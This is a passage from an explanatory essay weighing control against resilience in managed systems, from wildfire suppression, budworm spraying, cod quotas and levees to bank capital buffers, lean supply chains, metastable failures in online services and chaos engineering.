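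The clearest evidence that this mattered comes from the Jemez Mountains of New Mexico. A tree that survives a fire keeps a scar in that year's growth ring. *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries* (Wion, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) uses scars from 110 sites across 240,000 hectares. Between 1508 and 1899, a fire that scarred at least a tenth of the sites came about every three years, and the longest gap was 12 years. The next significant fire after 1899 came in 1977. Since 1995, severe fires have cleared the trees from about 61,000 hectares, a quarter of the landscape. Shrubs and grass have taken over large areas, and few conifers are growing back.

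Wion and colleagues tested whether fires like these could have happened before. They placed patches of severe fire as large as the modern ones at random on a map of the sites. Every arrangement destroyed some of the sites, and on average the patches burned 38% of them within 30 years. Because the scarred trees had survived for centuries, severe fires on this scale cannot have been a regular part of the forest's history.

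Frequent small fires stopped, fuel accumulated, and severe fires then shifted part of the forest into another state, a sequence close to the one Holling and Meffe describe. But the small fires had stopped by about 1900, decades before the ten o'clock rule, because livestock had eaten the grass that carried fire and Indigenous people no longer set fires. Centrally controlled suppression kept fire out for much of the next century, but it caused only part of the loss.

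The pattern also doesn't hold for every forest. Wion and colleagues note that lodgepole pine and high-elevation spruce and fir have long burned in severe fires and are adapted to recover. *Are High-Severity Fires Burning at Much Higher Rates Recently than Historically*, a 2015 paper, reports that the area burned by severe fire increased in the southern Rockies but not in the northern Rockies or the Pacific Northwest. Its data predate the past decade of fires.

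Climate is the main rival to fire suppression as an explanation for the growth in burned forest. Williams, Hansen and colleagues (2025) report in *The Western United States Large Forest-Fire Stochastic Simulator (WULFFSS) 1.0* that the forest area burned each year in the 11 westernmost mainland states grew tenfold between 1985 and 2024, even as spending on suppression rose. They cite an earlier estimate that human-caused climate change accounted for about half of the forest area burned from 1984 to 2015. *Large role of anthropogenic climate change in driving smoke concentrations* attributes 33 to 82% of all area burned between 1992 and 2020 to human-caused climate change, depending on the region. Wallace et al. (2026) conclude with high confidence that the rapid increase in burned forest is mainly due to human-caused warming. They reject the argument that overzealous suppression created the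 problem and that better forest management can solve it.

Fuel and drought multiply each other's effects, so subtracting these percentages from 100 does not give the share of fire due to suppression. Suppose that a forest with little fuel burns 1,000 hectares a year in a cool climate and 2,000 in a warm one, while a forest with a lot of fuel burns 2,000 and 10,000. If the climate is now warm and the forest has a lot of fuel, removing either the warming or the extra fuel would reduce the burned area by 80%. Williams and colleagues describe an interaction of this kind in many semi-arid forests, where fire exclusion is partly responsible for how strongly burned area responds to warming and drying. A manager therefore cannot conclude from a large climate share that fuel is unimportant.

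UC Santa Barbara's *Climate Change and Fire Suppression* describes simulations in which the effects of climate change and suppression varied with local conditions, even within single watersheds. At some dry sites, warming reduced fire severity because less vegetation grew.

### What happens when crews stop the mild fires

Suppression can also make the average fire more severe even without a build-up of fuel. Crews easily put out fires in mild weather but often fail in extreme weather, so most of the land that still burns does so under extreme conditions. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "suppression bias". In *Fighting every wildfire ensures the big fires are more extreme*, Kreider writes that the 2% of fires that escape suppression account for about 98% of the area burned in a typical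 year.

To illustrate the bias, suppose that mild fires in a region would burn 9,000 hectares a year, a tenth of it severely (killing most trees), and that extreme fires would burn 10,000 hectares, half of it severely. Without suppression, 5,900 of the 19,000 burned hectares burn severely, or 31%. If crews put out every mild fire and no extreme ones, 5,000 of 10,000 hectares burn severely, or 50%. Fires are then more severe on average, even though the severely burned area has fallen by 900 hectares. That benefit disappears if the fuel that the mild fires would have burned later enlarges the extreme fires by 18%.

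Kreider and colleagues used a simulation because almost no landscape is free of fire suppression. They ran thousands of fires under identical conditions and changed only the suppression. Severity in their model runs from 0, for unburned land, to 3.

| Suppression in the model | Average change in severity across levels of dryness | Time for yearly burned area to double as the climate dries | Time to double as fuel accumulates |
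|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39 years | 94 years |
| Maximum: stops nearly all but the most intense fires | +0.21 | 14 years | 19 years |
| Progressive: suppresses intense fires more heavily than mild ones | −0.04 | 44 years | 133 years |

In the model, maximum suppression raised fire severity as much as 102 years of climate drying did. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area under maximum suppression, compared with 4% without suppression. Maximum suppression still reduced the total area burned, and the short doubling times for that area describe growth from a lower starting point.

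The progressive policy matters more for the wider dispute. It is still a form of control, but it lets some mild fires burn and concentrates effort on intense ones. Fires were slightly milder under this policy than with no suppression, and burned area grew most slowly. In this model, the harm comes from the choice of which fires to suppress, and a decision analyst could find the better policy by including severity and future fuel in the objective.

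### The return to full suppression

Federal agencies have instead moved toward full suppression of wildfires. In *Wildfire letter of intent 2025*, Forest Service chief Schultz (2025) told the agency to suppress fires "as swiftly as possible" and to expect very few chances to use natural fires. In April 2026 the interior secretary set a presumption of full suppression for every wildfire on his department's land, according to E&E News' *Burgum’s wildfire mandate*. The U.S. Forest Service's *Chiefs 2026 Fire Letter of Intent* (2026) extended full suppression to every unplanned fire on national forests. In the Interior Department, fire officials now make the final decision on whether a fire may burn, a decision land managers used to make.

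Critics regard this as lock-in, in which agencies respond to the results of suppression by suppressing more. A Forest Service spokesperson gave Becker and colleagues more immediate reasons, saying that crews were too stretched in the summer of 2026 to supervise fires for ecological benefit and that a fire that escaped might not get reinforcements. The agencies have also kept other ways of reducing fuel. USDA's *Secretary of Agriculture Issues 2026 Wildfire Readiness Memorandum* (2026) combines full suppression with an instruction to remove barriers to prescribed fire, which reduced the severity of later wildfires in the studies described earlier.

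Scale partly determines whether prescribed fire can replace the lost small fires. AGU's *Nearly three-quarters of western US overdue for wildfires* (2025) reports that nearly 38 million hectares of the West have burned less than expected from their fire history. Johanna Nosal, a former Forest Service forester, told Becker and colleagues that planned burning would never "scratch the surface" of what needs to burn.

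By late October 2026, wildfires had burned 9 million acres (3.6 million hectares) nationwide, the most by that date in at least a decade, according to KJZZ's *2026 wildfire season cost 20 lives and hundreds of homes* (2026). The Forest Service had credited its work in 2025 with holding the area burned on national forests to nearly half the ten-year average. Neither year is a fair test of the policy, because the burned area varies greatly with each year's weather, while fuel takes much longer to build up.

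Nearly 80% of the area burned in Oregon's record fire season was rangeland in the east of the state, where cheatgrass, an invasive annual, has largely displaced deep-rooted native grasses, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Wildfire in Oregon ‘getting worse,’ poses ‘generational challenge’* (2026). Cheatgrass regrows every year, so those fires are weak evidence about a century of fuel accumulating in forests, even though they count towards the total area burned.

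Firefighter deaths have intensified the dispute over fire suppression. Utah Public Radio's *This year's deadly fire season has slowed down* (2026) reports 18 deaths on the fireline by mid-October, compared with a ten-year annual average of 15.5. Vicki Christiansen, a former head of the Forest Service, named aggressive suppression as a possible factor. The agency replied that attacking fires early keeps them from becoming long and dangerous. A difference of two or three deaths is within ordinary year-to-year variation, so the total cannot show whether aggressive suppression contributed.

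### Spruce budworm in eastern Canada

In Holling's other forest example, aircraft began spraying insecticide over New Brunswick in 1952 to keep fir trees alive for the province's pulp mills until a budworm outbreak passed. In Holling's account, the spraying saved large areas of mature fir, which budworm feed on, so the insect persisted at moderate numbers and the mills came to depend on spraying that the province could not safely stop. He expected the eventual outbreak to cover a larger area than an uncontrolled one.

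That prediction depends on how outbreaks start and end. In the model Holling's group developed, birds and other predators hold the budworm at low numbers until the trees mature and give the budworm more food and shelter than the predators can search. The outbreak then lasts until much of the fir is dead. In *Population Dynamics of the Spruce Budworm* (1984), the entomologist T. Royama analysed New Brunswick's long records and concluded instead that budworm numbers follow a slow cycle of about 35 years, driven largely by parasites and disease. If so, the outbreak would decline even with plenty of living fir, and saving trees would not make it permanent.

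Later events fit Royama's account better on this point. Budworm numbers in New Brunswick fell during the 1980s and stayed low for about two decades after spraying ended. Nova Scotia declined to spray in the 1970s, and budworm killed most of the mature fir on the Cape Breton highlands. The comparison is rough because the two provinces have different climates and forests, but it suggests that spraying saved a lot of timber without causing the larger disaster Holling expected. The cost of spraying and its effects on other wildlife are separate objections.

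New Brunswick is now trying a more ambitious form of control, meant to stop the outbreak rather than keep trees alive through it. After a new outbreak began in Quebec in 2006, the province and its partners adopted an "early intervention strategy" in 2014. Crews count the larvae that overwinter on branches and spray places where numbers are low but rising, before the insects do much damage.

In *Positive Results of an Early Intervention Strategy to Suppress a Spruce Budworm Outbreak after Five Years of Trials* (2019), MacLean and colleagues report that crews treated more than 420,000 hectares over five years. Larval numbers in northern New Brunswick were well below those across the border in Quebec, which had no such programme. This is encouraging evidence for control, but the trials were not randomised, and part of the decline may have been natural. Five years is also short compared with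 a 35-year outbreak cycle. If the programme suppresses the budworm for decades, New Brunswick will have more mature fir at risk if spraying fails, so Holling's concern about dependence remains unresolved.

The episode also produced one of the better examples of adaptive management. Holling and Sundstrom recall that the New Brunswick project identified experiments that "eventually flourished", changed the province's monitoring and forest inventory, and introduced management at three scales. They credit much of this to Gordon Baskerville, a local partner who continued to lead the work after the modellers had finished. Holling founded the project, but their account suggests that his group contributed something useful even if its theory of outbreaks was partly wrong.

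### Northern cod

The cod off Newfoundland and Labrador supported fishing for about five centuries. Catches peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, when large foreign trawlers were working the area. Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles in 1977 and aimed to catch about 20% of the fishable stock each year, deliberately less than the rate expected to give the maximum sustainable yield. The stock nevertheless collapsed, and the government closed the fishery in 1992, putting about 30,000 people out of work.

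Holling and Sundstrom blame a style of ecology that was too simple, static and certain. Carl Walters, who helped develop adaptive management, and Jean-Jacques Maguire give a more specific explanation in *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse* (1996). Scientists had estimated the stock partly from how much commercial trawlers caught for a given effort. Cod gather in dense groups, and skippers are good at finding them, so catch rates stayed high while the total number of fish fell. The estimates were therefore far too high, so quotas meant to take 20% of the stock took much more. The same survey error destroyed the stock under the 20% rule in the opening section.

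The government then delayed the correction, mainly to protect jobs. When scientists lowered their estimate in 1989, the old target implied a quota of about 125,000 tonnes, but the government set 235,000. In practice, its objective had changed from a cautious harvest to steady employment, and fishing continued at a rate that no one had recommended on biological grounds.

The cod collapse mostly does not follow the suppression path. Managers did not make the cod population more uniform to control it, and their harvest rule was cautious on paper. The government's reluctance to cut quotas fits the account of dependence and lock-in. Decision analysts can fairly say that the stock estimates and quotas failed, not optimisation as a method, but the agency's method gave it little reason to suspect that its estimates were wrong. Unusually cold water in the early 1990s may also have contributed, though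 researchers still disagree about how much.

Cod have recovered slowly and only partially. The federal government reopened the commercial fishery in 2024 with a quota of 18,000 tonnes, and raised the quota to 38,000 tonnes in 2025. The reopening followed a new assessment that used older data and lowered the stock size below which cod are classed as "critical". This moved the stock into a better category, although its numbers had barely grown since about 2017. The lower threshold may well be more accurate, but a government that allows fishing close to it is again depending on a good estimate of the stock's size.

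### Levees and room for rivers

A levee is a bank that keeps a river off its floodplain. People who no longer see small floods feel safe on the protected land and often build there, which geographers call the "levee effect". Gilbert White described the problem in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945).

Suppose property worth $100 million stands on a floodplain that floods one year in ten, and each flood destroys half its value. The average loss is $5 million a year. A levee that holds back all but the worst flood in a century reduces the average loss to $0.5 million a year. If people then build until the property is worth $1.5 billion, the average loss rises to $7.5 million a year, and one flood destroys $750 million instead of $50 million.

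The extra building also has benefits. If each dollar invested there earns two cents a year more than it would elsewhere, the additional $1.4 billion earns an extra $28 million a year, far more than the $2.5 million by which flood losses now exceed their original level. A decision analyst might therefore approve of the levee and the growth behind it, provided the objective also accounts for deaths and the burden of a single enormous loss. The planner goes wrong by treating the amount of property as fixed when the levee will change it.

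The claim that levees encourage building on floodplains is hard to test, because governments tend to build levees where towns are already growing. *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (Ding et al., 2023) compared protected floodplains in the United States with the counties around them. After levees were built, development accelerated more on the floodplains than in the counties, but this effect weakened from the late 1970s. That change suggests the levee effect is not inevitable. Rules on land use and insurance can limit it while the levee stays in place.

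The Netherlands combines both approaches. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, the mathematician David van Dantzig calculated how high dikes should be by comparing the cost of raising them with the reduction in expected damage. This was an early and influential use of optimisation in public policy. In 1995, high rivers forced about 250,000 people to leave their homes. The government then began the Room for the River programme, which moved dikes inland, lowered floodplains and dug side channels instead of relying only on higher dikes. The programme spent about €2.3 billion at more than 30 places and raised the flow that the Rhine's branches could safely carry from 15,000 to 16,000 cubic metres a second.

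The programme gave the water more space, as the resilience school recommends, but engineers chose the measures with detailed models and still depend on dikes. Holling and Sundstrom describe a similar choice in Kristianstad, a small city in southern Sweden. After a major flood, the city rejected further dike building and drainage and chose a plan that integrated the wetlands with the ways people used them.

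### Where control has worked

Hilborn and colleagues found in *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (2020) that intensively managed fish stocks were doing better than lightly managed ones, which is evidence against the claim that tight management usually makes stocks fragile. They examined stocks with scientific assessments, which supply about half of the world's reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were increasing and had reached the abundance that managers aim for. In regions with less developed management, fishing rates were about three times as high and stocks were about half as abundant.

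Most of those successes came from reducing harvests, so they show that managers controlled fishers more than fish. They are also evidence against the idea that less management would be better. Cox warns against that idea too, because the failure of central control does not imply that loose or local control will succeed. Without any control, each crew has a reason to catch fish before the others do. Cox adds that local communities and private companies can also become locked into harmful methods.

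Some newer assessments are less encouraging. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's 2025 review of 2,570 stocks classed 64.5% as fished within sustainable levels, with more than 90% in the well-managed north-east Pacific but only about 35% in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. Edgar and colleagues (2024), in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, compared past estimates for 230 fisheries with later, better-informed ones and found that the earlier estimates were often too high for overfished stocks and that some apparent recoveries had never happened. The error resembles the one behind the cod collapse, so the record of managed fisheries may be somewhat worse than it looks. However, this error does not explain why stocks with little management are generally in poorer condition.

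Eradication campaigns go further and aim to remove a disturbance completely. Smallpox still infected more than 10 million people a year when the World Health Organization intensified its campaign in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. During the campaign, health workers kept the goal of eradication but changed their method as they learned, relying less on mass vaccination and more on finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it.

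Rinderpest, a virus that killed cattle and wild grazing animals, disappeared from the Serengeti in the 1960s after the surrounding cattle were vaccinated, and from the world by 2011. Without the disease, the Serengeti's wildebeest population grew roughly fivefold. The animals ate much of the grass that had fuelled fires, and trees spread. Removing the disease therefore reduced another disturbance, fire, and changed the whole ecosystem in a way that most conservationists welcomed.

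Eradication avoids the main danger of suppression because the disease cannot return from the wild once the last chain of infection ends. Smallpox had no animal host and its vaccine gave long-lasting protection, whereas a forest will always have lightning and fuel. But after smallpox was eradicated, countries stopped vaccinating, so most younger people lack the immunity that also protected against mpox, a related virus that has since spread more widely. The benefit of eradication far exceeds this harm, which public health agencies can manage with newer vaccines.

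### How often managers have experimented

Adaptive management was meant to help agencies choose between control and restraint by testing both. In *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (1997), Walters reviewed 25 attempts to plan adaptive management. Only seven led to large management experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and replication. Many projects spent years improving computer models instead of trying different policies. Some managers feared the cost or political risk of a deliberate experiment, and some researchers and officials had an interest in keeping existing programmes.

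These obstacles are inherent in the method, so better drafting would not remove them. An experiment benefits future managers, but present managers pay for the monitoring and take the blame if one of the policies does badly. An official who proposes an experiment must also admit to not knowing which policy is best. Holling and Sundstrom blame the failure in the Everglades on the lack of a respected leader. Both of their successful cases had such a leader, Baskerville in New Brunswick and Karl Magnusson in Kristianstad.

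Mallard hunting rules in the United States are the clearest long-running example of combining adaptive management with optimisation. Since 1995 the US Fish and Wildlife Service has set the rules each year using several competing population models. It compares the models' predictions with surveys, gives more weight to the models that did better, and calculates the best rule for the updated weights. The method works partly because mallards, unlike old forests and single large fish stocks, breed quickly, are surveyed every year, and suffer little lasting harm from one bad season.

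### The selection problem

The cases of cod, budworm and the ten o'clock rule became famous because something went wrong. Studying only such cases cannot show whether control raises the risk of collapse, even if they all followed Cox's sequence exactly.

Suppose agencies manage 1,000 ecosystems, 800 tightly and 200 loosely. Over 50 years, 80 of the tightly managed systems and 40 of the loosely managed systems collapse. Tight control has halved the risk, from 20% to 10%. Yet a researcher who studies only the 120 collapses will find that two-thirds happened under tight control, and may well conclude that control is dangerous. Adding more collapses would not correct the mistake, because the researcher would still lack data on the systems that survived.

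Examples of success are biased in a similar way. Smallpox and rinderpest are the only diseases people have eradicated, while a worldwide campaign against malaria stalled in the 1960s as mosquitoes became resistant to insecticide and funding fell. Assessed fish stocks are mostly valuable ones in countries that can afford good management, and those countries may also have better courts, coastguards and alternative jobs. Hilborn and colleagues' comparison is still more informative than a list of famous collapses, because it includes both stocks that did well and stocks that did badly.

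To test Holling and Meffe's argument fairly, researchers would choose the systems before looking at the outcomes. They could take every assessed fish stock in a region, or every levee district established in a given decade, and measure how much management reduced variation in the early years. They would then compare later losses among systems that faced shocks of similar size.

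## Efficiency and resilience in finance, supply chains and computing

Managers of banks, factories and data centres have a constant incentive to cut spare capacity, because it earns nothing in an ordinary year. These systems should otherwise be easier to manage than forests, since people designed them, keep detailed records of them and can buy spare capacity at a known price. Some ecologists have proposed a single formula for how much spare capacity any network should keep, whether it carries food between species or money between industries.

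### A formula for the right amount of slack

Ulanowicz, Goerner and colleagues (2009), in *Quantifying sustainability*, measure how streamlined a network is from the flows between its parts. Let p(i,j) be the share of all flow that goes from part i to part j, p(i) the share that leaves i, and q(j) the share that arrives at j. Then

H = −Σ p(i,j) log p(i,j)

X = Σ p(i,j) log [p(i,j) / (p(i) q(j))]

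a = X/H

H grows as the flow spreads over more links. X measures how much knowing the origin of a unit of flow narrows down its destination. The ratio X/H, called a, is 1 if each part sends flow to only one place and receives it from only one place, and it falls towards 0 as alternative routes multiply.

Suppose a factory supplies a shop through two warehouses that each handle half the goods. The network has four links, each with a quarter of the flow, so H is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. For every link, p(i,j)/(p(i)q(j)) is 0.25/(0.5 × 0.25) = 2, so X is 1 bit and a is 0.5. With one warehouse, a is 1.

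Ulanowicz and colleagues argue that a network is too disorganised to last when a is close to 0 and has no alternative routes in reserve when a is close to 1. They first propose a score proportional to −a ln a, which is zero at both extremes and peaks at a = 1/e, or about 0.37. They multiply the score by the total flow to get what they call robustness. Their measure does not refer to a specified set of disturbances, unlike robustness as defined earlier.

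| Warehouses | a | −a ln a | Deliveries lost if one warehouse closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.347 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.367 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.366 | 25% |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.347 | 12.5% |

The score reflects the danger of relying on a single warehouse. But it is the same for two warehouses as for eight, even though closing one would stop half the deliveries in the first case and only an eighth in the second. A manager who maximised the score would choose three warehouses, regardless of their cost or the risk of fire.

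The main example in the paper has a similar problem. In the cypress wetlands of southern Florida, carbon passes from prawns to alligators through fish, turtles and snakes, and a is about 0.31. If the fish, the most efficient route, displaced the other two, the total flow would rise by 19% and a would be 1, but a fish disease could then cut the alligators off from this food. If the fish died out while turtles and snakes remained, the total flow would fall by only 3%, which illustrates the value of spare routes well. However, a would rise to about 0.39, closer to the peak, so the score would increase slightly just after the network lost its main route.

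Ulanowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the peak need not fall at 1/e. They add an adjustable exponent to the formula and set it so that the peak falls at a = 0.46, the centre of the range of their ecosystem data. They chose the centre because the data did not favour any part of the range. They also report that newer, more detailed descriptions of ecosystems tend to have lower values of a, which suggests that the ratio depends partly on how finely researchers divide a network. In the warehouse example, recording eight warehouses as one company would raise a from 0.25 to 1, even if the flow of goods stayed the same.

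The paper leaves open "how well (if at all)" the analysis applies to economies, but Goerner, Lietaer and Ulanowicz (2009) present the measure as an explanation of long-term economic health. Lietaer, Ulanowicz and colleagues (2010), in *Is Our Monetary Structure a Systemic Cause for Financial Instability?*, conclude that relying only on national currencies makes the financial system unstable. To justify the peak as a target, they would need to show that economies close to it suffer less from shocks than those further away. A pattern among surviving ecosystems cannot establish that, because ecosystems and economies face different shocks and have different things to lose.

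### Banks that diversify in the same way

The ecological argument has a more specific form in finance. Andrew Haldane and Robert May argue in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011) that banks can each reduce their own risk in a way that makes the whole system more likely to collapse. Haldane worked at the Bank of England, and May was the ecologist who had studied the stability of randomly assembled communities.

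They illustrate the argument with N banks and N unrelated kinds of asset. If each bank holds a different asset and fails with a small probability ε, all of them fail together with probability εᴺ. If every bank instead holds an equal share of every asset, the banks are identical, and each one fails with probability

Nᴺεᴺ / N!

Banks that spread their money identically fail together, so the probability that one fails is also the probability that they all do. With five banks, spreading the money reduces each bank's risk of failure from 10% to 0.026%, but makes a collapse of all five 26 times as likely, raising its probability from 0.001% to 0.026%.

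Those numbers are a weaker argument against identical banks than they seem. Identical banks fail so rarely that a regulator should prefer them unless the collapse of all five costs more than about 2,000 times as much as the failure of one. The better reason to worry is that real banks share more than a list of unrelated assets. Before the 2008 crisis, as Haldane and May point out, they had come to rely on the same short-term funding, the same structured credit products and the same statistical models of risk. An error in a shared model can affect every bank at once, and adding more assets of the kinds the model misjudges does not protect them.

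Failures can also spread from bank to bank. Haldane and May draw on *Systemic risk*, in which May and Arinaminpathy (2009) study simple networks of banks that lend to each other. A bank with $100 million in assets, $80 million of them outside the banking system, might have borrowed equally from four other banks of the same kind. If its outside assets lose a tenth of their value, the bank loses $8 million. This loss first reduces its capital, which is the amount by which its assets exceed its debts.

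| Capital of each bank | Loss beyond the first bank's capital | Loss to each of its four lenders | Banks that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 million | none | none | 0 |
| $4 million | $4 million | $1 million | 1 |
| $1 million | $7 million | $1.75 million | 5 |

A bank's capital protects other banks as well as itself. In this example, the losses shrink as they spread because several lenders share them. Haldane and May consider two other channels more dangerous because their effects do not shrink in this way. Failing banks sell assets quickly, which lowers the value of the same assets held by healthy banks. Frightened banks also stop lending to each other, which forces their borrowers to call in loans too.

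One proposal for making banking more resilient is for banks to hold larger reserves of capital and of liquid assets, meaning cash and anything a bank can sell quickly. Regulators would require the most from banks whose failure would do the most harm, much as epidemiologists concentrate on people who infect many others. They would also encourage diversity among banks and separate risky trading from ordinary banking, so that losses in one do not cause the other to fail.

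Some scientists doubted that such simple models could support policy. Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?* (2011) quotes the physicist Neil Johnson, who wanted rigorous statistical validation before anyone used the models to make recommendations. The economist Thomas Lux was more favourable and considered knowledge of network structure essential to studying systemic risk.

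### What bank buffers cost and prevent

Regulators adopted much of this programme in the international Basel III rules. Banks must now fund at least 7% of their risk-weighted assets with common equity, the safest kind of shareholders' money, compared with 2% before the crisis. The largest international banks need 1 to 3.5 percentage points more. Large banks must also hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

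The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (2010), which wrote the rules, estimated their costs and benefits in advance. In its models, each percentage point added to the capital ratio raised interest rates on loans slightly and reduced yearly output by about 0.09%. Raising the ratio from 7% to 8% reduced the chance of a banking crisis from 4.6% to 3.0% a year. The committee put the typical total cost of a crisis at 63% of a year's output, which makes the reduced risk worth about 1% of output a year, or about eleven times the cost of the extra capital. Each further point prevents fewer crises, so the case for very large buffers is weaker.

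Historical evidence supports buffers for a different reason, which is that countries with better-capitalised banks recovered faster after a crisis. *Bank Capital Redux* (Jordà, Richter and colleagues, 2021) reported this from 17 advanced economies since 1870, but found no sign that those countries had fewer crises. In the terms used here, capital increased engineering resilience but may not have kept the system away from the threshold for a crisis. The comparison cannot rule out a preventive effect, since banks may have held more capital where they expected more trouble.

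Building up buffers quickly can also harm the economy. Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2019) studied European banks that regulators ordered to raise their capital ratios in 2011. Those banks mostly met the requirement by lending less, and firms that depended on them invested less. Demanding extra capital during a slump may therefore deepen it, which is one reason Haldane and May would have banks build buffers in booms and run them down in recessions.

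In March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day, about a quarter of its deposits. Credit Suisse was meeting its capital and liquidity requirements a few days before the Swiss government arranged its rescue that month. A buffer sized for a month of heavy withdrawals gives little protection when depositors can move their money within hours and expect everyone else to do the same.

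### Lean supply chains

Just-in-time production lets manufacturers hold smaller reserves because parts arrive shortly before the factory needs them. This reduces storage and interest costs and makes defects easier to trace. The system works well while deliveries are reliable.

In the spring of 2020, carmakers expected a long slump and cancelled orders for computer chips. Chipmakers used the freed capacity to make chips for phones and laptops. Demand for cars recovered sooner than expected, and carmakers could not get enough chips. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would reduce vehicle production in 2021 by 7.7 million. Low stocks of chips made the shortage worse, but the carmakers' mistaken forecast also contributed to it.

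Toyota, which invented just-in-time production, did better at first. Reuters reported in 2021 that the company had reviewed its supply chain after the 2011 earthquake in Japan and asked suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of chips. Toyota kept most factories running through the first half of 2021. In September it too had to cut planned output, by 40%, when the pandemic closed suppliers in south-east Asia.

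A company might stockpile chips but hold little stock of almost everything else because chips cost little compared with the profit lost when they run out. Suppose a factory makes 120,000 cars a year, earns $5,000 on each and puts $500 worth of chips in each. Four months' stock of chips costs $20 million to buy and, at 15% a year for interest, storage and obsolescence, $3 million a year to hold. Without it, a four-month halt in supply would cost the factory $200 million. The stock pays for itself if such halts happen more than once in about 67 years. Four months' stock of $10,000 batteries would cost $60 million a year to hold, so it would pay for itself only if halts happened more than once every three or four years.

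### The case against bringing production home

Many governments responded to the pandemic by trying to move production home. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries, modelled the effects of doing this on a large scale. World trade would fall by more than 18% and world output by more than 5%, and output would become less stable in more than half of the economies modelled. Global Trade Review's *Reshoring supply chains could shrink global trade by 18%, OECD warns* (2025) reports that Canada and the United Kingdom would each lose over 10% of output and that no country would gain.

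Moving production home can make supply less steady because accidents, strikes and storms happen at home too. Suppose each supplier fails completely in one year out of ten. A country that relies on one domestic supplier has a 10% chance each year of losing its whole supply. If it buys equally from five suppliers that fail independently, its average loss is the same, but its chance of losing more than half its supply is under 1%. In 2022 the United States, which made nearly all of its own baby formula, ran short after a single factory in Michigan closed because of contamination.

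Disruptions are not always independent, however. In 2020 many governments banned exports of masks and medical equipment just as every importer needed more. The OECD's measure of stability covers the whole economy, so a country might still reasonably pay to produce at home a few goods that it cannot do without for a month. More trade also does not automatically mean more suppliers. The review finds that the number of products that countries buy from a limited range of suppliers was 50% higher in the early 2020s than in the late 1990s. Nearly all of the increase came from countries outside the OECD, and China's contribution to this concentration rose from 5% to 30%.

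Trade can also make a loss larger but recovery faster. Brookings' *Coping with climate shocks* (2023) describes simulations in which an open economy that specialises in farming loses more income in a drought than a closed one but recovers faster. Imported food keeps prices steady, so workers leave farming for other jobs and the land has time to regenerate. In a closed economy, food prices rise and keep people farming the damaged land. Secure property rights remove this trade-off in the simulations because they give owners a reason not to overuse the land.

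### Services that cannot recover from a brief overload

The pandemic prompted the computer scientist Moshe Vardi to argue, in *Efficiency vs. Resilience* (2020), that computer science had made the same mistake as economics: it had prized efficiency and neglected resilience. One of his examples was PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages by the links that point to them. It was efficient, but website owners soon learned to manipulate it. Vardi wanted programmers to consider resilience when they design an algorithm instead of leaving it to the people who run the system.

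Engineers of large online services have since documented a more direct link between efficiency and fragility. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) describe how a brief shock can overload a service, which then stays overloaded after the shock has passed. They call these metastable failures and note that engineers find them much easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

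Retries are a common reason that computing services stay overloaded after a short fault. Suppose a service can process 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. Users' software resends any request that isn't answered in time, making up to three attempts. A short fault now creates a queue. By the time the service reaches a request, the user's software has stopped waiting and sent another, so the service produces answers that nobody is waiting for. The load rises to 2,400 requests a second and stays there after engineers repair the fault.

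| Normal load (requests a second) | Load if every request takes three attempts | After a brief fault |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 900 | recovers |
| 800 | 2,400 | stays overloaded |

At 800 requests a second, the service has two alternative stable states, working and overloaded, just as a shallow lake can be either clear or turbid. It also shows hysteresis, since engineers may have to turn users away until normal traffic falls below about 333 requests a second to restore the service, even though it was handling 800 before the overload.

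Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries kept more than half of them going. Most of those with a known duration lasted hours, and one lasted three days. Engineers directly reduced the load to recover from over half of the failures. At least four of the 15 major outages in the previous decade at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud computing provider, were metastable failures. That count covers only outages serious enough for a public report.

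Operators accept the risk because it saves money. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If the operator adds a cache, a fast store of recent answers, that handles 90% of requests, the service can take 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database, which would need ten times its capacity to handle them.

Limiting retries can be an alternative to adding capacity. If the service in the retry example limited repeat attempts to a tenth of normal traffic, the load after a fault would be at most 880 requests a second, and the service could work through the queue with no new servers. A decision analyst would say that the original design left out this cheap constraint. Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, considers the paper by Bronson and colleagues important but says that it overstates its novelty, since control engineers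 and operations researchers already knew of similar failures. But an operator who knows the general pattern still has to find out which part of a large service is vulnerable. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) combine queueing theory with simulation to predict the conditions under which a service would fail to recover.

### Breaking things on purpose

Some companies test their services by deliberately causing failures. In 2011 Netflix described Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off randomly chosen servers in its live service during working hours, when engineers are present to fix any problems. Because programmers expect these shutdowns, they have to write software that keeps working when a server fails. The practice resembles letting small fires burn, because it accepts frequent small disturbances to avoid a rare large one.

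Basiri and colleagues' *Chaos Engineering* (2016) turned the practice into a method similar to adaptive management. Engineers choose a measure of normal service, such as the number of videos customers start each second. They predict that it will hold steady during a particular fault, inject the fault for a small share of users and compare them with the rest. If the measure drops, they have found a weakness and can stop the test quickly.

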